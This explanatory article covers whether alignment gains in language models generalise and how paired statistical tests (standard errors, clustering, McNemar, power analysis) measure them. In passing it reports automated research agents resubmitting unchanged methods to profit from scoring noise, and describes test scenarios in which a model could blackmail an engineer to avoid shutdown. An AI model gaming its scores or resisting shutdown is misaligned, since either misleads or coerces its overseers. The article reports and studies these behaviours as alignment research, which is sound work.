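# Whether alignment gains in language models hold across models and tasks, and how paired comparisons test it

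## What it means for an alignment gain to generalise

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. Developers change the model or its outputs to get the behaviour people want, which usually means being helpful and honest and avoiding harm. An alignment gain is a measured improvement in this behaviour after such a change. Researchers measure the gain on particular models, questions and samples of output. It generalises to the extent that it also holds for models, questions and outputs they did not measure.

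### Changing a model and scoring the result

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller and more selective set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests paired with good answers and adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make answers of that kind more probable. In preference training, people see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher under the second model.

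Output correction does not change the weights of the original model, called the upstream model. A separate model reads the request and the upstream model's answer, then writes a revised answer, which the user receives instead. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such correcting model.

Researchers usually test whether an alignment method worked with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many alignment failures already have public benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, name MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals. A few lines of code can score an answer that is a letter or a number. For free-form answers, researchers often use an AI judge, a language model that grades each answer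 against written criteria or picks the better of two.

Automated judges make mistakes, and some have consistent biases. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to check a judge's grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation leads evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily, which may not be what they care about.

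### The uncertainty in one score

A benchmark score is an average over the questions in the benchmark, and another set of equally suitable questions would have given a somewhat different average. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) therefore treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on such a draw and the score on the whole pool. Halving it takes four times as many questions. A score of 80% on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The same score on MATH, which has 5,000 problems, has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

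A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the score. In these two cases it runs from roughly 74% to 86% and from roughly 79% to 81%. If researchers repeated the exercise many times with new draws of questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for chance in the draw of questions and in the answers, so it gives no information about a different kind of question or a different model.

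### Three claims behind one reported gain

Suppose a paper reports that training raised a model's score on an honesty benchmark from 60% to 70%. The most modest reading is that the gain would reappear if both versions of the model answered the same questions again. Even then it can fail to reappear, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. NAAIMES notes that outputs vary even with the randomness setting at zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests on its servers.

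How much the answers vary depends on the questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. The models' results on any single table question were more consistent than their results on any single logic question, so one run is a less reliable guide to the next on the logic task. People or software can also try to exploit this kind of noise. Chen and colleagues set AI agents to search for better training methods and caught some of them resubmitting an unchanged method, which could raise its score only through noise in the scoring.

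A broader reading is that the gain holds for other tasks. These can differ from the original task by varying amounts, starting with new questions of the same kind. NIST therefore distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has the wider confidence interval because it includes uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions. As a result, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy on the same data.

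Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, illustrates the longer distances. Jo trained models to match the spread of human answers to survey questions.

- On unseen questions from the same domain, the match held.
- On other topics it depended on how closely the topics were related, as politics is to trust in institutions.
- On unrelated tasks the training could do damage: some models lost creative ability.

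Jo concludes that training a model to imitate survey respondents generalises in inherently unpredictable and unstable ways. The same change helped, had little effect or did harm, depending on where it was tested. Imitating survey respondents faithfully differs from being honest or harmless, so the result does not establish how safety training generalises.

Readers may also take the reported gain to hold for other models. Chen and colleagues tested this by having agents develop training methods on small open models, of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), then applying selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The improvement persisted. This is good evidence that the gain holds in moderately larger models, but much weaker evidence that it holds in the largest commercial models, which are far more than five times the size of a 2-billion-parameter model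 and have had far more training.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. For example, a method might raise scores on one benchmark for a dozen models because each model learns the quirks of that benchmark. The gain would then hold across models but fail on a different task.

### What is carried over

In the claim "it works on other models", "it" can mean different things. With output correction, it can be a single trained component. Ji and colleagues trained their correcting model once and attached it unchanged to eleven upstream models, including some that outsiders can use only through a company's interface, without access to the weights. The same trained model therefore produced every result, and only the answers it had to correct varied. An upstream model whose answers are already good leaves little to correct, so a small gain there does not necessarily mean that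 the component has stopped working.

Other studies test whether a training recipe (the data, the objective and the settings) generalises. Rerunning a recipe on another model produces a new set of weights, and that model may learn something different from the same examples because it starts with different knowledge and tendencies. The result also depends on chance, because training involves random choices. When Chen and colleagues tested methods proposed by human researchers, they trained the target model three times for each method, with different random seeds. Evidence that a recipe transfers has to come from repeated training runs like these, so it takes more compute to gather than evidence about a component.

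A behaviour can also carry over within a single model, from the situations in its training to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Anthropic's Claude family on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. They then placed it in fictional scenarios where it had to act for itself, using software tools, and could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. The rate of such misconduct fell to about zero, although the training examples contained only advice to users. These scenarios were "out of distribution", meaning that they differed in kind from the training examples.

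This last result concerns one developer's models. Whether the recipe generalises depends on whether the same advice data would improve another company's model, and Kutasov and colleagues caution that other base models may respond differently. Their experiments used mainly Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. They also report improvements in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but say they have no systematic evidence on how the techniques change with scale.

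### Ten questions before and after a change

Whatever kind of generalisation a study tests, the evidence usually comes from comparing a model before and after a change. The table gives invented results for an original model and two altered versions of it on ten questions, with each answer scored 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
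|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Version A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Version B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

An unpaired comparison treats the two models' scores as separate lists. It finds 7 against 5 for both versions and has to allow for the possibility that one list came from easier questions. A paired comparison takes the difference between the models on each question, so a question that is easy for both adds nothing to the difference. It shows that Version A improved on two questions and got worse on none, while Version B improved on four and got worse on two.

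The average gain is 20 percentage points in both versions. In the paired comparison, the standard error of that gain is about 13 points for Version A and about 25 for Version B. The unpaired comparison gives about 23 points for both, so it doesn't distinguish a change that only added good answers from one that also made some good ones bad. Pairing usually reduces the standard error because models tend to find the same questions hard, and Miller recommends it wherever practicable. Version B is an exception because the change reshuffled which questions the model failed.

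Even Version A is weak evidence. If the change had no real effect and each altered score was equally likely to go up or down, both would go up one time in four. Real studies need many more questions, and sometimes they have to use an unpaired comparison, for example when two developers publish scores from different subsets of a benchmark.

### Tests that nobody tuned on

Pairing controls for the difficulty of the questions. But if researchers try twenty versions of a method on the same questions and report the best one, some of that version's lead will be luck or a fit to those particular questions, and pairing does not correct for this. A held-out evaluation does, because it uses a test that nobody used to develop, tune or select the method.

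NAAIMES gives a rule of thumb for testing what models can do, which applies equally to testing how they behave. Evaluators should first look closely at a handful of items, then adjust prompts and settings on a tuning set of 70–80% of the items and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final result. NAAIMES lists failing to separate tuning data from reporting data among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. A stricter NIST programme of July 2026, which PYMNTS described in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, tests models on data their developers cannot access, so the questions cannot leak into training and inflate the scores.

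If the held-out 20% of a benchmark resembles the other 80%, a good result on it supports a claim about similar questions and not much more. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios that closely imitated their blackmail test lowered misconduct on that test, but not on held-out audits that covered a wider range of behaviour.

### Decisions that rest on these comparisons

Developers choose their training methods this way. Kutasov and colleagues describe a process that is now standard at Anthropic. Researchers form a hypothesis about the cause of a bad behaviour, try fixes until one also improves a held-out test, then apply that fix in a full-scale training run and watch for unexpected effects. Most of the changes to Claude's safety training data between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 came from lessons learned in this work. Anthropic also studies what happens inside its models,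 partly because it needs to anticipate how training will shape their alignment (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Developers also base public safety claims on test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, compares them with the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on a standard set of safety tests and describes the results as mixed. In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, which NAAIMES defines as whether test results generalise to real-world conditions.

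Wrongly claiming that an alignment gain generalises can leave a developer worse off than making no claim. Kutasov and colleagues call training on close copies of a test risky because it makes misaligned behaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it elsewhere.

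## Comparing two models on the same questions

Miller illustrates paired analysis with a choice between two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, for work that involves coding and mathematics. The models have invented scores on real benchmarks, including MGSM, which consists of school mathematics problems translated into several languages.

| Test | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead (points) |
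|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 |

Miller first prints Dreadnought's HumanEval score as 87.7%, but the stated difference of 3.1 points needs 86.7%, the figure in a later table.

Dreadnought leads Galleon on two of the three tests, by slightly wider margins than Galleon's lead on MATH. But only the MATH lead is statistically significant, meaning that its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Explaining this requires knowing how often the two models succeed on the same questions and whether the questions come in related groups. The same calculation applies when comparing one model before and after alignment training.

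### Working with per-question differences

Without pairing, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On MATH, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference has a standard error of nearly 1 point.

In a paired analysis, the average of the per-question differences equals the difference between the two average scores, so pairing leaves the estimated gain as it was. Only the standard error changes:

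1. Subtract the average difference from each question's difference, square the results and add them up.
2. Divide by n − 1, where n is the number of questions. This gives the variance of the differences.
3. Divide by n and take the square root.

For Version A in the ten-question example above, two differences are 1, eight are 0 and the average is 0.2. The squared deviations from that average add up to 2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04 = 1.6. Dividing by 9 and then by 10 gives 0.0178, and the square root of that is 0.133, or the 13 points reported in the example.

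The saving comes from a standard identity. The variance of a difference is the variance of the first score plus the variance of the second, minus twice their covariance, which is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. In terms of standard errors:

paired SE² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × correlation × SE(A) × SE(B)

If the two standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 minus the correlation. Pairing therefore leaves the standard error unchanged when the correlation is zero and increases it when the correlation is negative, as it is between the original model and Version B.

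Miller gives an example in which both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each score has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between them has a variance of 1/6 without pairing. Pairing subtracts twice the covariance of 1/24, which leaves 1/12, a cut of one half. Miller instead gives 1/9, a cut of one third, which appears to be a slip. In the MATH comparison, where the correlation is also 0.5, pairing lowers the standard error from 0.96 to 0.68 points, which also halves the variance.

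With real models, pairing reduces the number of questions needed by about this much. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared every pair of five open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four benchmarks, for a total of 40 comparisons. The median reduction was a factor of 2.15.

A smaller standard error does not always change which differences are significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models with similar accuracy on the same 1,497 questions. Pairing lowered the standard error of a difference from roughly 1.6 points to 1.3. Five of the fifteen differences were significant with or without pairing, and three remained significant after a correction for running fifteen tests.

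### Questions that come in groups

The 2,500 questions in MGSM are 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in one language will probably fail it in others, so ten translations of one problem provide less information than ten separate problems. Reading tests have a similar structure, with several questions about each passage. The ordinary standard error is too small for such tests because it is calculated as if the questions were independent.

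A clustered standard error accounts for the grouping of questions. The analyst adds up the questions' deviations from the average score within each group, then squares each group's total. Adding these squares, taking the square root and dividing by the number of questions gives the standard error. If the deviations within a group are unrelated, they largely cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If a model gets whole groups right or wrong, the deviations add up and the standard error is larger. At the extreme, each group counts as a single question.

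Miller calculated both versions for real Anthropic models:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, the clustered standard error is about three times the ordinary one. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of questions, DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. DROP has around sixteen questions per passage and RACE-H has three or four, which probably explains part of the difference between the two benchmarks. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, the ordinary standard error also understated uncertainty more when groups were larger and when the correlation within them was higher.

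To compare two models, the analyst applies the same procedure to the per-question differences. If a passage is equally hard for both models, its difficulty cancels out. Clustering still matters if one model's advantage is concentrated in certain passages or problems.

With pairing on all three tests and clustering on MGSM, Miller's comparison comes out as follows:

| Test | Galleon's lead | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Correlation |
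|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.5 | 0.7 | +1.2 to +3.8 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | −3.1 | 2.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 | 0.64 |
| MGSM | −2.7 | 1.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 | 0.37 |

Pairing does not change the conclusion on any of the three benchmarks. On MATH, an unpaired interval would run from about 0.6 to 4.4 points and would also exclude zero. HumanEval has too few questions for a 3-point lead to be significant with either method. (Miller's printed standard errors and correlation for HumanEval imply a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference, not 2.1, but the interval includes zero in both cases.) On MGSM, Dreadnought's lead would look significant if the analyst ignored clustering and kept the same correlation, because the standard error would be about 1 point.

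Miller suggests that a careful analyst would lean towards Galleon as the better model, despite the first impression that Dreadnought is better. That goes somewhat beyond the results. Galleon is better on MATH, but Dreadnought's advantage on HumanEval may also be real even though it is not significant, and it could be large, since the interval reaches −7.2.

### Wins, ties and losses

In many alignment studies, a person or an AI judge compares two models' answers to the same request and records a win, a tie or a loss for the new model, without scoring each model separately. These results are already paired, so the standard error of the net win rate follows from the same reasoning.

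Count a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. The average of these numbers is the net win rate, w, which equals the share of wins minus the share of losses. The variance of any set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Here the square is 1 for a win or a loss and 0 for a tie, so the average of the squares is simply the share of wins plus the share of losses. Therefore:

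standard error of w = √((share of wins + share of losses − w²) / n)

Dividing by n instead of n − 1 makes no practical difference with hundreds of comparisons. In the invented results below, each row has 200 comparisons and a net win rate of 20%.

| Wins | Ties | Losses | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 150 | 5 | 3.2 | 14% to 26% |
| 90 | 60 | 50 | 5.7 | 9% to 31% |
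| 120 | 0 | 80 | 6.9 | 6% to 34% |

For a given w, more ties make the estimate more precise, so a reader can't work out the interval from the net win rate and the number of comparisons alone. Some studies instead report a win rate that counts a tie as half a win. This rate equals 50% plus half of w, and its standard error is half that of w. In the middle row it would be 60%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Dropping the ties would give 64%, because 90 of the 140 untied comparisons were wins.

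### Counting the questions that changed

Answers scored as acceptable or unacceptable also produce wins, ties and losses. A question is a win if only the new version answers it acceptably, a loss if only the old version does, and a tie otherwise. Suppose that the honesty benchmark in the earlier example, on which training raised the score from 60% to 70%, has 100 questions with these results:

| | After: acceptable | After: unacceptable | Total |
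|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: acceptable** | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| **Before: unacceptable** | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The formula for the net win rate gives the 10-point gain a standard error of 4.4 points and a confidence interval from 1.5 to 18.5.

The sign test counts how many questions changed for the better and how many for the worse. Training changed the result on 20 questions, 15 for the better and 5 for the worse. If training had no overall effect, each changed question would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that 20 tosses split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5, in either direction, is 4.1%. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%.

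The calculation leaves out the other 80 questions, because a question with the same result before and after is no evidence about the direction of the change. Unchanged questions do affect the size of the gain. With 900 more of them, the p-value would still be 4.1%, but the gain would be 1 point instead of 10.

McNemar's test uses the same two numbers but with a normal approximation instead of the exact coin-toss probabilities. It squares their difference and divides by their sum. Here that gives (15 − 5)² / (15 + 5) = 5, which corresponds to a p-value of 2.5%. If training had improved 30 answers and worsened 20, the scores would still be 60% and 70%, but the result would be 100/50 = 2 and the p-value about 16%.

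The sign test is the exact version of McNemar's test, and the two p-values differ because the exact version is overcautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version would find a difference where none exists, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should do so about 5% of the time. The exact version did so at most 3.7% of the time in any scenario, so it misses more real differences than the version with the normal approximation. The rate for the approximate version exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.4%.

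The mid-p test, their preferred compromise, subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In the honesty example, this gives 4.14% − 1.48% = 2.66%. The test's false positive rate stayed within 5% in every scenario, and it detected real differences almost as often as the normal approximation did.

The choice of version can change a conclusion. In one of Fagerland and colleagues' medical examples, 16 of 161 patients improved after a treatment and 6 got worse, which gives an exact p-value of 5.3% and a mid-p value of 3.5%. They advise against ever using the exact version, and also against a corrected form of the normal approximation that behaves much like it. But the library for comparing language models described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) has a McNemar option that uses the exact version when fewer than 25 questions changed and the corrected form otherwise.

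All of these versions assume that the questions are independent. If the 20 changed answers were to questions about two reading passages, a 15 to 5 split would be much weaker evidence.

### How many questions a comparison needs

A test can miss a real improvement because it has too few questions. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the test detects with that probability.

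A result is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured results scatter around the true difference, so if that were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all tests would miss it. For 80% of them to clear the line, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. The standard error is the square root of V/n, where V is the variance of the per-question differences. Solving for n gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference of size δ:

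n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes four times as many questions. Miller uses V = 1/9 and δ = 3 percentage points, calculates that about 969 questions are needed, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The value 1/9 comes from the error noted earlier, and using 1/12 instead gives about 727 questions.

However, the example also assumes finely graded scores with no randomness in the answers. When each answer is simply right or wrong, V is close to the share of questions on which the two systems differ. If that share is 20%, as in the honesty example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,740 questions. A thousand questions are too few unless the evaluators can lower V, for example by collecting several answers to each question.

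The formula gives these minimum detectable effects for right-or-wrong scoring, in percentage points:

| Questions | Systems differ on 10% | Systems differ on 20% | Systems differ on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The minimum detectable effect for the 100-question honesty benchmark is about 12 points. The invented 10-point gain was significant, but if the true gain is 10 points, a test with 100 questions would detect it only about 63% of the time.

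Kotawala checked the formula against real results by drawing the recommended number of questions at random from a benchmark and running McNemar's test on each draw. For each of three pairs of models, the test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of 1,000 draws, close to the intended 80%.

Several common sample-size calculators are designed for unpaired studies and return the number of questions for each of two separate groups. Kotawala also warns that multiplying this number by 1 minus the correlation, to adjust for pairing, gives only about half the questions a paired test needs. To tell an accuracy of 65% from one of 60% at a correlation of 0.3, this adjustment gives 515 questions, while the correct formula gives 1,028. Kotawala misreads Miller's sample-size formula, which is explicitly derived for paired analysis, as another unpaired one.

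### Tests with few questions

The confidence intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that an average over many independent questions approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, even if each score is zero or one. With few questions, the approximation can be poor. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how poor by simulating 80,000 sets of test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They set the true accuracy themselves, so they could check how often each interval contained it. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

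The failures are easy to see in real tests of 15 or 20 questions. If a model answers all 20 correctly, its estimated standard error is zero and the confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers can't show that the model never fails. Other intervals extend above 100% or below zero. In a paired comparison, the estimated standard error is also zero if two versions get the same result on every question, because all the differences are zero.

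Bootstrapping, a popular alternative, does not help when every observed answer is correct. It draws many new samples from the observed results, allowing repeats, and measures how much their average varies. Here every new sample would also be all correct, so the average would not vary.

For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend one of two replacements. The Wilson interval includes every possible value of the true accuracy for which the observed score would be unsurprising. It tests each value using a standard error computed from that value, not from the observed score. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian method starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, updates on the observed answers, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. For 20 out of 20, its range is almost exactly the same.

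Paired comparisons take more computation. The Bayesian version draws thousands of possible combinations of two accuracies and a correlation. It weights each combination by how well it predicts the observed pairs of results, then takes the middle 95% of the weighted differences. In simulations of short paired tests, only the Bayesian intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should. The same was true for clustered questions.

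These simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried cases where this assumption was wrong, such as models that nearly always succeed. The Bayesian method's coverage was still generally no worse than that of the normal approximation, and often better.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title suggests. Both accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't say how many questions are enough to make it safe. The approximation is doubtful for HumanEval's 164 questions, so the interval for Galleon and Dreadnought on that benchmark is only approximate.

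Short tests are also becoming more common as evaluators move to specialised tasks where each item is expensive. Labelling one set of 510 legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million. Even a long benchmark produces small samples if researchers split it into small categories and report each one separately. Better intervals describe the uncertainty correctly but do not reduce it, so a 15-question test will still miss most moderate improvements.

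### Leaderboard gaps too small for the benchmark

Public leaderboards often rank models whose scores differ by a point or less. Kotawala used the sample-size formula to check whether the benchmarks have enough questions to detect such small gaps. For each pair of models, Kotawala calculated how many questions a test would need to detect a true gap the size of the observed one with 80% power. If the benchmark has fewer, the pair is "unresolved".

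Among the 40 comparisons of small open models, 11 were unresolved. These were all seven with a gap of 2 points or less and four of the ten with a gap between 2 and 5 points. Every larger gap was resolved. One unresolved comparison was between Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version, the kind of before-and-after comparison that alignment studies make. Of 1,172 science questions, only the tuned version was right on 81 and only the original was right on 63. This 1.5-point gap has a p-value above 10%, and a test would need about 4,100 questions to detect a gap of that size reliably.

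Kotawala then compared neighbours among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved. Five of the nine appear here:

| Ranks | Gap (points) | Correlation | Only the higher-ranked model right | Only the lower-ranked model right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.93 | 284 | 76 | 778 |
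| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 1,680 | 1,454 | 5,787 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 1,449 | 1,439 | 2,727,127 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 352 | 242 | 4,628 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 787 | 684 | 13,086 |

The gap alone is a poor guide to the number of questions needed. The first two rows have similar gaps, but the second needs more than seven times as many questions because its two models more often fail on different questions.

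A pair of models needs stronger evidence to count as resolved than to count as significantly different. For any single pair, the gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors, which is equivalent to a p-value below roughly 0.5%, and Kotawala acknowledges that this standard adds no information to the p-value. The models ranked eighth and ninth differ significantly, with a p-value of about 0.8%, but resolving them would take about a thousand more questions than the benchmark has. Four of the nine pairs are unresolved, while three are indistinguishable by the ordinary 5% rule.

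For one pair of models tested on HellaSwag, which asks for the right ending to a short passage, one model alone was right on 295 questions and the other alone on 249. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 4.9% with the normal approximation and 5.4% in the exact version, so even under the ordinary 5% rule, whether the difference is significant depends on the version used.

Treating the subjects in MMLU-Pro as clusters raises the number of unresolved pairs from four to six out of nine. The largest change is for the models ranked fourth and fifth, which are 6.6 points apart. The number of questions needed to resolve this pair rises from 433 to 13,621, because the lead comes mostly from certain subjects. The correlation within subjects is only 0.036, but with about 860 questions per subject, that is enough to multiply the number needed by more than 30.

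Whether the adjustment is appropriate depends on the claim. A claim that one model is better on these 14 subjects doesn't need it, because the subjects are fixed. A claim about other subjects has to allow for a different selection, and 14 is a small sample. Kotawala presents the result as a sensitivity check. Other ways of grouping the questions left between five and nine pairs unresolved.

Kotawala could do all this because the leaderboards publish the result for every question. Developers often publish only totals, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test to compare the MMLU scores of nine models from Meta's Llama 3 report. After correction for the 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant, including a 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on about 14,000 questions. A paired test would probably be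 more sensitive, and some of the three gaps might be significant under it.

Miller recommends that developers report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever they compare models. If the paired standard error is missing, readers can still calculate it from the correlation and each model's own standard error, without seeing individual answers.

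## Sampling many answers to each question

The calculations so far used one answer from each model to each question, and some of the measured differences would have changed if the models had answered again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025, revised October 2026) separates the randomness in models' answers from the effect of which questions are on the test. It covers more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks.

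Data noise is the uncertainty from testing on one sample of questions rather than another. Prediction noise is the uncertainty from a model giving different answers to the same question. Their variances add up to the total variance.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers test a model on 400 questions before and after changing it. The invented figures below are each version's chances of giving an acceptable answer.

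| Questions | Number | Original | Altered | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Medium | 200 | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| Hard | 100 | 10% | 30% | +20 |
| All | 400 | 50% | 65% | +15 |

The data variance measures how much the true difference varies between questions. The true difference is 0 on a quarter of the questions and 0.2 on the rest, with an average of 0.15, so the data variance is ¼ × 0.15² + ¾ × 0.05² = 0.0075.

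The prediction variance comes from the answers. An answer that is acceptable with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which averages 0.17 for the original model and 0.18 for the altered one. The two models choose their words independently, so these add up to 0.35. If each model answers every question K times and the analyst averages the scores, this part shrinks to 0.35/K:

paired SE = √((data variance + prediction variance / K) / n)

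The same reasoning gives the unpaired standard errors, in percentage points:

| | One answer | Ten answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Paired | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Pairing removes only the variation from question difficulty that the two models share, and averaging many answers to each question reduces only the randomness in those answers. Either method alone leaves a standard error of at least 1.8 points here, but using both can reduce it to 0.4.

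Adding new questions reduces both kinds of noise. If each model answered 4,000 different questions once, the standard error would be 0.9 points, slightly lower than with ten answers to each of 400 questions. Repeated answers are useful mainly because running a model again often takes less work than writing and checking a new question.

An average of five answers still contains a fifth of the prediction variance, which an analyst can easily mistake for data variance. Wang corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of it. In a check with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of the data variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. More questions don't help because the same bias affects each of them.

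### How large each kind of noise is

Wang's most detailed data come from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem. In paired comparisons, data noise typically produced less than half as much standard error as prediction noise, and so made up less than a fifth of the total variance. Averaging enough answers to each problem would therefore cut the total standard error by more than half.

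Prediction noise also exceeded data noise on most other benchmarks at ordinary randomness settings. Wang attributes this to current models learning from similar data by similar methods, so that pairing models of similar ability removes most of the data noise.

For HumanEval, Wang estimates how far apart two typical models with about 50% accuracy must score for the difference to be significant:

| Method | Standard error (points) | Difference needed (points) |
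|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

With pairing and averaging, the true difference must be about 3 to 6 points for an 80% chance of crossing the lowest of these thresholds.

Wang also suggests that, on tests with one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference is roughly the standard error of one model's score. By this estimate, pairing roughly halves the variance, which is close to the median factor of 2.15 that Kotawala measured. This rule of thumb fails on multiple-choice tests when models do little better than guessing, because their lucky guesses fall on different questions and pairing removes little of the variance.

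### Training curves that never cross

Developers often test a model repeatedly during training and plot its score. If one training method's curve stays above another's, the advantage looks reliable. Wang examines two such runs, A and B, which started from the same saved model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. B scored higher throughout.

Every point on both curves comes from the same 500 problems. If those problems happen to suit B, B will lead at each step, so curves that never cross do not rule out data noise. Wang gives an extreme case with two models, each of which always repeats its answers. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and the other gets 52. Repeating the test would reproduce the two-question gap every time, but on another 100 questions, either model's score would typically move by about five questions.

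To include data noise, Wang used bootstrapping to draw new sets of 500 problems. When the analysis ignored pairing, A beat B on many of these sets. With pairing and one answer per problem, B's lead was 1.7 times its standard error (a z-score of 1.7, with a p-value of about 9%). Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the z-score to 3.5 (a p-value of about 0.05%).

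The size of this increase is plausible. In these runs, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise, so the formula above predicts a z-score of about 3.6 after averaging five answers. The curves pointed to the right conclusion, but only because data noise was small, which nobody could have known from the curves alone. Averaging over saved versions also changes the claim slightly, because it shows that B was better over a stretch of training, while a developer releases only one version.

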